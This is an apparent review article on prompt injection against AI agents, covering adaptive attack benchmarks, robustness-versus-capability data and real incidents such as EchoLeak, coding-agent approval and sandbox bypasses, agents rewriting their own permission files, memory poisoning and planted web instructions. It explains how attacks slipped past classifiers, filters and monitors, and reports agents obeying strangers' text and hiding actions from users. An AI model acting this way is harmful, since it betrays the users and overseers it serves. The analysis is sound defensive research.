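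All twelve defences try either to make the model resist attacks or to detect the attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside content, because most of the attacks they chose could not have succeeded against them. Such defences suit a narrower range of tasks.

### A cheaper attacker, and defences that held

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and sometimes gave it a filter's confidence score. Ma and colleagues built *AutoDojo* to test what an attacker with fewer resources could do. This attacker has only six rounds, and its only feedback is how often an injection works. It also needs a single text that works across several user requests, since a real attacker seldom knows what the user will ask. In each round, a language model reviews the best attempts so far, guesses what kind of defence is active and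 writes a new injection.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but the revised injections succeeded 28.0% of the time. The attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, another filter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so a near-zero rate with a defence on that model was not evidence that the defence worked.

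Defences that limit the agent's actions did better. Revision raised the rate against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini from 2.6% to only 6.4%, and the rate against Progent stayed at 7.7%. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it may go, was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

These figures are lower bounds too. Against some weak defences, *AutoDojo* did worse than the fixed message because Ma and colleagues required each new injection to differ from the ones *AutoDojo* started with. Still, with the same number of trials on the undefended agent, it succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier methods, including RL-Hammer.

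### A hundred attempts at 1%

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1-p)^k = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

for 100 attempts, and about 95% for 300. A resistance rate of 99% on a single attempt therefore offers little comfort to someone who receives email from strangers all day.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the true figure can be lower or higher. It is lower when the success rate averages 1% but varies widely between cases. If the attack has a 2% chance in half of the cases and none in the rest, 100 attempts break about 43% of all cases. If it always works in one case out of a hundred and never in the others, 100 attempts break 1% of cases, the same as a single attempt.

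CAISI measured the effect of repeated attempts on five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% within 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate within 25 attempts would have been almost 100%, so some of the tasks must have been much harder than others.

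Hofer and colleagues found a similar effect in two attacks on GPT-5. Injections written for one task succeeded 4.5% of the time on average, and injections written for many tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time. After four separate runs of each method, the single-task injections had broken about 14% of the cases and the multi-task injections had broken 30%. The single-task successes were concentrated in fewer cases.

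The formula underestimates the true figure when the attacker learns from failure. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate on undefended GPT-5 Mini, which would still be 0% under the formula after any number of repeats. The adaptive search succeeded in three quarters of the cases, typically within about 60 queries. A defender can also adapt between attempts, for instance by blocking an account that keeps sending suspicious text, but these benchmarks don't model that.

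### Counting the attacker's computation

Attempts also differ in cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations instead of queries. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes a 250-token answer therefore uses about 3.5 trillion. One step of gradient search, as they ran it, tests 128 candidate texts of around 100 tokens and computes a gradient, which comes to about 180 trillion. A test that allows ten queries to each attack gives the gradient attacker roughly fifty times as much computation as someone trying ready-made jailbreak templates.

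Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of jailbreaks that have succeeded as computation increases, then use the curve to find how much computation it takes to reach 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this took about 400 trillion operations with gradient search, 39 trillion with a language model revising its attempts, and 23 trillion with templates. Compared with the half-billion-parameter version, the larger model required 20 times as much computation with gradient search but only 2.8 times as much with templates. After ten template attempts, the success rates were 99% against the small model and 94% against the large one.

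The tests covered jailbreaks on open models of up to 8 billion parameters, and no attack ran for more than ten steps. Gradient search normally runs for about 500 steps, so when the curve never reached 50%, the attack may have stopped too early. Counting operations also leaves out human labour, and an expert who finds an attack in an afternoon may use almost no computation. For attacks on agents, the money and working hours spent would probably be more informative, but few evaluations report them.

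### What makes two scores comparable

A robustness score should be reported with at least five details: the number of attempts, the attacker, the attacker's access, the goals that counted as success, and the safeguards that were active. PIGuard's results in the following two tests, which used related Gemini models, show why. It stopped every fixed attack in both, but its performance under adaptive attack differed widely between them.

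| | *The Attacker Moves Second* | *AutoDojo* |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Up to 800 queries per case | Six rounds of revision per goal |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Pro, evolutionary search | Gemini 3.1 Pro, diagnosis and rewriting |
| Access | The agent's output and PIGuard's confidence score | Only how often the injection worked |
| Goals | Office, chat and travel tasks, with an injection for each case | Banking, chat and travel tasks, with one injection for several requests |
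| Safeguards | PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Attack success rate | 71% | 4.6% |

Someone choosing a filter could quote either number. The first is closer to what a determined attacker with inside knowledge of the filter could achieve, and the second to what an outsider could achieve on a small budget. Because all five conditions changed at once, the two results can't separate the effect of the attacker's budget from that of the model behind the filter.

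## Has robustness kept pace with capability?

A common claim is that the capability of language models has grown faster than their robustness. In its strongest form, the claim is that more capable models are no harder to attack. In weaker forms, it is that robustness improves more slowly than capability, only in some settings, or only when developers train for it.

Whether robustness has kept pace with capability is hard to test because resistance depends on the attacker as well as the model. A science exam stays the same as models improve, but attackers get better models too. Let $R_k(d, a)$ be the attack resistance rate of a defending model $d$ after $k$ attempts by an attacker $a$. A tester can keep $a$ fixed and compare defenders, or keep $d$ fixed and compare attackers. In practice both improve, so a fair test has to let both change together.

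### Size and training in earlier models

Increasing model size alone has done little to improve robustness. The larger GPT-3 models of 2022 were generally easier to hijack than the smallest one, and later jailbreak tests on small open models gave mixed results. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Within ten attempts, gradient search succeeded 99% of the time against the smaller version and 73% against the larger. When a language model revised the attacks instead, the success rates were 99% against the smaller version and 97% against the larger.

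Further training can make a model easier to attack. The same researchers tested Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at four stages of its training. Every kind of attack worked on the base model. After fine-tuning on example conversations, ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded 50% of the time within ten attempts. That rate rose to 67% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 90% after a last stage of reinforcement learning. The success rate of gradient search rose less over the same three stages, from 31% to 52% and then 54%. Developers normally release the final version, which in this case was less robust to both attacks than the first fine-tuned version.

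Safety training also had mixed results. Extra safety training lowered the revising attacker's success rate against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 98% to 75%, but raised that of gradient search from 36% to 67%.

Google had clearer success with prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models against planted instructions. SecurityWeek reports that in one email scenario, an attack that kept promising injections and discarded the rest succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, both now out of date. Gemini 2.5 was more capable, but Google had also worked on its resistance to such attacks, so the improvement can't be credited to capability.

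### Thirteen models and 464 attackers

The public competition that CAISI helped to analyse covered more developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of the 271,588 attempts succeeded, about 3.2%. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a job, such as sorting email or fixing a bug, and the participant attacked by writing the text in one place that an outsider could plausibly control. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

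Attackers succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600. The share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded was much higher. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The concealment rule also lowered the success rates per attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but almost half of those didn't count as successes because its reply failed the other criteria.

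For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. It would have leveled off for the stronger models if participants had been running out of weaknesses to exploit.

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was

$$r = -0.31, \quad p = 0.3$$

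More capable models were slightly harder to attack. But with only thirteen models, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time if there were no real relationship. If the measured correlation is accurate, capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness between models ($0.31^2 \approx 0.1$).

The correlation is weak because models with similar capability can differ in robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, robustness did rise with capability, as the attack success rate was 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, and note that the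 results of a 2025 competition on attacking agents also suggested this. The data fit this conclusion well, but comparing whole families can't identify which part of the training made the difference.

The conditions partly favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation before writing anything and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they could not follow up on the agent's reply.

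### What carries over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 of these that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model with 235 billion parameters, worked on Opus 4.5.

One family of attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. It worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. Models trained separately by different developers evidently share some weaknesses.

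The rerun also gives a little evidence on whether models are more robust when they reason at run time, working through a problem in text before acting. Against Kimi K2, 30% of the attacks succeeded with reasoning and 35% without. Participants had found some of these attacks against the reasoning version, which would tend to raise the 30% figure, so the true benefit may be larger than five points. Most of the other models ran with reasoning off, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have gained as much.

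Newer models resist the old attacks much better. Of the rerun attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

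This is real progress against a fixed set of attacks. But participants wrote those attacks for older models, so the test is static for any model released since. The organisers also gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models, and the lab could have trained later models on them.

### What developers report

Developers publish their own robustness results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In OpenAI's results, indirect injections have persistently succeeded more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when the attack came through the chat, and higher ones when it came through tools or outside content. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted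 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. An indirect injection in this test was therefore 287 times as likely to succeed as a direct one.

Anthropic's results depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Opus 4.5 still did better in that test than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded.

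By mid-2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5. These figures are comparable because the same test was used for all three models. The 33.6% figure for Opus 4.5 may come from a different set of attacks, so the fall to 2.0% doesn't establish a trend.

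Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is a strong result, but a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still record no failures in about one in twenty tests of this size. This calculation applies only to attacks like those in the test.

An agent's environment can affect its robustness as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A company that moves an assistant from a coding environment to a graphical interface may therefore lose more robustness than it gained from the last model upgrade.

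The differences between settings were smaller in the public competition. Across all models, attackers succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that called tools, 3.1% on agents that used a screen and mouse, and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, with attackers succeeding in 16.2% of attempts when it used a screen and mouse.

Agents are also vulnerable during long tasks, according to PromptArmor, an AI security company. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests agents on extended office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models.

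OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

### A swarm of attackers

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether scores below 1% meant that prompt injection was solved. A model can score well by recognising that a request is malicious, without recognising that a tool result has no authority to make requests at all. To separate these two abilities, they gave the attacker harmless goals.

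In one of their 100 scenarios, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The booking tool returns text containing an injection meant to make the agent record specific blood pressure and heart rate readings with a health-tracking tool. This would hurt nobody, but the user never asked for it. The researchers built the scenarios from 249 invented tools in 53 subject areas, always taking the user's task and the attacker's goal from different areas. An attack succeeded only if the agent called the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended values.

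Their second reason for using harmless goals is that harmless steps can add up. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine administrative jobs, but together they make a ransomware attack. Still, an agent that would record a heart rate for a stranger might refuse to send the stranger a salary file. The results measure whether agents obey the wrong source, and can't be converted directly into rates of serious harm.

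The attacker was a group of 16 agents, all running on the same language model and organised into eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 injections per scenario, for a total of 320. After every test, the agent saw the defending model's response and a score, which gave partial credit for results such as the right tool with a wrong value. Teammates shared notes, read summaries of other teams' notes and could look up the best injections found so far. Each team started with a suggested strategy from a collection the researchers had built by attacking an older version of Gemini.

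For these tests, Google switched off the safety classifiers and other injection defences that its products add outside the model, so the results describe the Gemini models alone.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
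| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

*Attack resistance rates found by Kurakin and colleagues. The last column allows 320 queries per scenario, and the others 150.*

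With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, no model resisted in every scenario. Argon itself resisted most often, in 87 of 100 scenarios after 150 queries and 66 after 320. Gemini 3.6 Flash and the three open-weight models resisted in one scenario out of 100.

The attackers broke Argon in 13 of the 100 scenarios with the first 150 queries and in another 21 with the next 170. If every query had the same chance of success as the first 150, they would have broken it in about 26 scenarios in total instead of 34. With only 100 scenarios the difference could be luck, but it is what one would expect from attackers that learn as they go.

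Robustness also depended on the attacker's skill. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 79% of attacks by the weakest Gemini attacker and 31% of attacks by the strongest. Nearly all of the drop came when the attacker changed from a Flash model to Argon, since the three Flash models were about equally good at attacking. Kurakin and colleagues read the attackers' work and found that Argon's agents consulted the shared rankings more often, so they converged sooner on promising ideas. They were also better at presenting the unrelated tool call as a required step in the user's task and at wording their attacks less suspiciously.

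Reading the defender's reasoning helped the attacker. When the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could see what the defending model wrote before acting, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%, and the resistance of another copy of 3.8 Flash fell from 73% to 61%. A developer that shows users a model's full reasoning therefore also gives attackers useful information.

Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models skilled at prompt injection also tend to be skilled at other kinds of hacking. Argon scored far higher than the other attackers on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. But the link looks weak among the rest. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, yet Argon resisted about 97% of attacks by each.

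The researchers also ran a smaller test with Google's outer defences switched on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in six within 25 queries. A public attack tool succeeded in two. The goals, attacker and budget all differed from the main experiment, so the low count does not show how much the outer defences contributed.

### Open-weight models

The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the clearest examples of capability without robustness. Kurakin and colleagues describe Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as strong on standard capability benchmarks, but all three resisted fewer than 10% of attacks even from Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini attacker. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 79% under the same conditions.

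Gemini 3.6 Flash is closed and has little in common with the three models except that it also resists injections poorly. Keeping the parameters secret is therefore not what makes a model robust, and the attackers in this study never used the parameters anyway. More likely, some developers have trained hard against injection and others haven't, or haven't succeeded. Such training doesn't guarantee robustness, since SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist injections, was among the open-weight models that did relatively badly in the public competition.

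Open-weight models can also carry out attacks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in roughly nine out of ten scenarios within 150 queries. Attackers can run open-weight models on their own computers, so no provider can notice the misuse and cut off their access to the attacking model.

### Closing the gap, or reopening it

The evidence that the best models' robustness is catching up with their capability comes from comparisons that use the same attacker on each model. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, successive Gemini models resisted 3%, 31%, 34% and 87% of attacks within 150 queries. The strongest attacker broke more than half of the scenarios within 150 queries on each of the three Flash models, but could not break half of them on Argon with 320. Anthropic's models also improved on a fixed test. The strongest form of the opposing view, that more capable models are no harder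 to attack, is false for these developers' recent models.

The opposing case starts by keeping the defender the same and changing the attacker. Argon resisted every attack by the three Flash models, and a tester who stopped there would have called it secure. A better attacker with a larger budget then broke it in a third of the scenarios. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface suggest that wider access has a similar effect.

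The experiment by Kurakin and colleagues also pitted each defender against an attacker of its own generation, which is a fairer comparison. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 17% of attacks by another copy of itself, compared with 82% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 87% for Gemini 4 Argon. Robustness therefore rose sharply relative to attackers' capability between 3.6 and 3.7, and has roughly kept pace since. The later differences are not much larger than the margin of error for 100 scenarios, and the step to Argon is more than a change of generation because Flash is Google's line of smaller models. The study included no Claude or GPT models.

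Robustness in Google's models can fairly be said to have kept pace with capability recently, but an attacker with the same model and enough patience still often succeeds. In the open-weight models tested, robustness has clearly fallen behind.

The stranger who wants the salary file can't send the office worker 320 emails and watch how her assistant responds to each. But anyone can buy access to most of these models, build a similar assistant and test attacks on it in private, then send only the email that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again.

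## What has happened to deployed systems?

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak confidential files. Such a leak is close to what the stranger in the inbox example wants. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said nobody had exploited it.

News coverage often fails to distinguish three kinds of evidence. In a demonstration, researchers attack a product, usually with invented data. A confirmed vulnerability is a flaw that the vendor has acknowledged and normally fixed, whether or not anyone exploited it. A criminal attack involves real attackers and sometimes a known loss. The Copilot flaw, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, is a confirmed vulnerability.

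### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching their mailbox, files and chats, and adding what it finds to the model's context window. Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone can send them an email that it may retrieve. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs got an email past a safeguard at nearly every stage.

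| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that screens for injections | The text read like instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Copilot retrieves it | Nothing kept outside mail apart from internal files | The email covered many workplace topics, so it matched many questions |
| The model writes an answer | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter did not recognise every way of writing a link |
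| The data leaves | A browser rule that limits where images can load from | A Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses |

The email got Copilot to put the most sensitive information it had into the address of an image. The user's browser requested that image automatically, sending the stolen data out with the request. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken image. The email also told its reader not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source.

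Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email by itself. Displaying an answer was enough to get data out, so removing the sending tool would not have stopped EchoLeak, although it would protect the office worker's salary file.

Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, but an employee who uses Copilot every day would probably ask one eventually.

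Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It is less certain which stage of the attack the fix addressed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot began stripping the overlooked kind of link, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content. They add that Microsoft "reportedly" introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. The first change closes the route by which the data left and the second limits what Copilot retrieves, but neither would help the model tell a stranger's instruction from an employee's.

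SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and repeats Microsoft's statement that no attacker had used it. The only known thefts were Aim Labs' own tests, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known instance of someone weaponising a prompt injection to steal data from a production system. In a blog post, Willison (2025) called the method an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

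### Coding agents and the tools they trust

An injection that reaches a coding agent can do more than leak text, because the agent runs commands on a developer's computer. Many developers let the agent run a list of harmless commands without asking and require approval for the rest. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an article about a 2026 report by OWASP, describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers bypass this approval. An attacker could tamper with the environment in which commands ran, so that a routine command for showing a project's branches would run the attacker's code, and the agent would not ask first because that command was on the list.

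That flaw is CVE-2026-22708. Another, CVE-2025-59532, allowed the output of OpenAI's Codex CLI to change the boundary of the sandbox meant to contain it. A CVE number is evidence that a flaw existed, but the article mentions no victims of either one.

Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists a July 2026 demonstration in which text one pixel high on a web page led Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to rewrite its own settings file and start a tool server that the attacker controlled. An agent that can edit the file defining its permissions can give itself new ones, so the limits in that file offer little protection once an injection succeeds.

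Attackers can also target an agent through its tools. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which each tool comes with a description of what it does. The description goes into the context window, and the model uses it to decide when to call the tool. Whoever writes the description can therefore plant an instruction in it, even after the user has approved the tool.

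The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was a package called postmark-mcp. Help Net Security reports that it went through fifteen clean versions, then added one line of code that sent data out, but doesn't report how many people were affected. Because the hostile part was ordinary code, even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected the users.

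For the largest criminal attack it covers, the article describes stolen credentials and no prompt injection, although its headline attributes most failures of agents in production to injection. In March 2026, attackers published their own versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models. These versions were available for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. An automated bot that needed no human direction after launch had exploited badly configured build systems and stolen the credentials needed to publish the package. The download figure is an upper limit on how many installations the attackers reached in those three hours, and many of those may have come to no harm.

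### Four findings in July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) grouped four pieces of research from July 2026, on a browser assistant, an agent's memory, a poisoned model and the connectors that link chatbots to other services. Adversa AI also described four teams attacking agents in about ten days, and said every attack entered through content that the agent read. This claim does not fit the browser attack, which requires the attacker to run code.

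The company Manifold Security found the browser flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. After an earlier flaw, Anthropic had restricted the tasks a web page could trigger in the extension to a fixed list of nine. Three of these read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. The extension starts a task when the user clicks a button, but it did not check that a person had made the click, so any other extension with access to Claude's website could fake one.

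By default, Claude for Chrome still asks for approval before it reads anything. It doesn't ask users who have switched on "Act without asking", and Manifold rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for them, compared with 7.7 for other users. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version then available and found the faulty code still in it. Manifold had reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the underlying weakness but closed the report because an earlier one already covered it, and had released no fix by 14 July. The case therefore falls between a demonstration and a confirmed vulnerability.

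Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term because the attacker can't write any of the text the model receives and can only choose which of Anthropic's nine prompts to start. The attack worked with all three Claude models the extension offered, as expected, since the fault is in the software around the model.

Other browsers have related problems. Under the same-origin policy, a browser normally stops one website from reading another's data. An agent in the browser can read and act on several sites, so it can carry data between them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that every tool the agent has, such as fetching pages or reading files, opens a path between areas that the browser used to keep apart. A team at the University of Washington examined seven agentic browsers, found ways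 around the policy in four, and carried out a working attack on one. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that hostile extensions could manipulate the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's.

Some personal agents keep notes about their user from one session to the next. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), a demonstration with unusually detailed results, tests whether one email can plant a false note. The attacker has no access to the victim's agent and no chance to revise the email. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent saves the false information, doesn't tell the user it has done so, and later behaves differently because of it.

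The researchers trained a model to write such emails by practising on a simulated agent, then tested it on 56 new cases. It succeeded in 87.5% of them against the personal agent OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's software and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are high for a single attempt, especially since the attacker had to meet all three conditions.

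Antipov (2026) reports in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, a Russian news article on the work, that Data Sentinel missed about 92% of the emails and that AgentDoG, which monitors an agent's actions, missed about 93% of the attacks. A model trained to ignore commands in outside data still saved the false information 49% of the time.

OpenClaw's developers objected to the set-up because they advise users to have a separate agent, with no access to memory or files, read untrusted mail and pass on only a summary. The researchers did not test this arrangement. It would keep the email's exact wording from the main agent, but a false statement might survive in the summary, so the objection is reasonable but not conclusive. The developers also pointed to a public challenge in which thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. As Antipov notes,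 that challenge tested data theft, not changes to memory.

Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than £75, The Next Web reports. Ten doctored training examples were enough to make it write code with a hidden security hole, even for requests unlike the examples. Larger models were easier to poison. This differs from adversarial robustness as usually measured, because the attacker changes the model beforehand. The input can be harmless, so tests with injected text would probably miss the attack.

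PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors between chatbots and services such as Gmail and Slack for six weeks, and 931 of them changed. Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. The Dropbox connector went from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. There is no evidence that these changes were malicious. But a company that approved the Dropbox connector when it had eight tools had not approved the other 16, and an attacker's change to a description would be hard to notice among more than a thousand legitimate ones.

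The Next Web concludes that in all four cases the model behaved properly and the failure lay in what surrounded it. This is right for the forged click and the connectors, but wrong for the poisoned model and doubtful for the memory attack, where the model followed instructions in a stranger's email. In all four cases, a system trusted something (a click, a note, a set of parameters or a tool description) without verifying where it came from or whether it had changed.

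### Planted text on the live web

Criminals have also begun to put injections on public web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. In both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their sites. They then placed instructions where people would not see them, such as outside the visible part of the page or in data meant for machines.

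One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It told coding agents that they could fix an error only by buying a $3 licence key, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The scam also targeted human programmers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as authoritative and rank it first.

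These pages are evidence of real attackers, but not that any user's agent obeyed them. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, and four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did so when it also had the genuine site. This comparison covers only one page, but it fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's point that the hard cases are those in which an agent has no way to verify a claim.

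Many users might not notice a $3 payment, which may be why the attackers chose that price. More campaigns seem likely, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for this purpose.

### Why the frequency is hard to estimate

Counting hostile pages would not reveal how often agents come to harm. For a given task, the chance of a loss is roughly

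$$P(\text{reads planted text}) \times P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{reads}) \times P(\text{action goes through} \mid \text{obeys})$$

Zscaler's test gives a rough value for the second factor: 4 in 26, or about 15%. If one task in 10,000 led an agent to such a page and every payment went through, about one task in 65,000 would end in a loss. If only one task in a million did, the loss rate would be about one in 6.5 million. A web crawl can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because agents visit the pages that search engines rank highly, and these attackers had manipulated the rankings. The 15% is also a share of models, not of agents in use, so it would understate the risk if one of the four models that paid were very popular.

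Victims may not know that anything happened. An employee targeted by EchoLeak would have seen a broken image, and the memory attack counts as successful only if the user notices nothing. Some employers don't know which agents their staff use. According to IBM data cited by Help Net Security, only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting AI tools that employees use without approval.

The best evidence is usually in vendors' logs, which outsiders can't inspect. Microsoft was better placed than anyone to look for attacks on Copilot, so its statement that there were none deserves some weight, but nobody outside the company can check how thoroughly it looked. Security companies publish more of their data, but it comes from their customers, who are not a random sample of users. The companies also sell protection against the attacks they report. Ravia's account of EchoLeak, for instance,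 ends by recommending Aim Labs' own product.

Public catalogues have gaps too. By mid-July, The Hacker News could find no catalogue number or Anthropic advisory for the flaws in Claude for Chrome. Among the agent projects in OWASP's survey, the workflow tool n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. A project can have many advisories because it has many flaws, many researchers examine it, or its developers are careful to publish what they find. OWASP also links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk, but one category may contain far more incidents than another, so this does not measure prompt injection's share of incidents.

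## How far can training make a model resistant?

Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak closed a route by which data could leave Copilot, but it did not make the model better at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email. Developers try to teach this through further training, in which a model sees many planted instructions and learns to continue with the user's task. The method comes from adversarial training for image classifiers, but it has no limit such as $\epsilon$ on what the attacker may change.

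### Training on conflicting instructions

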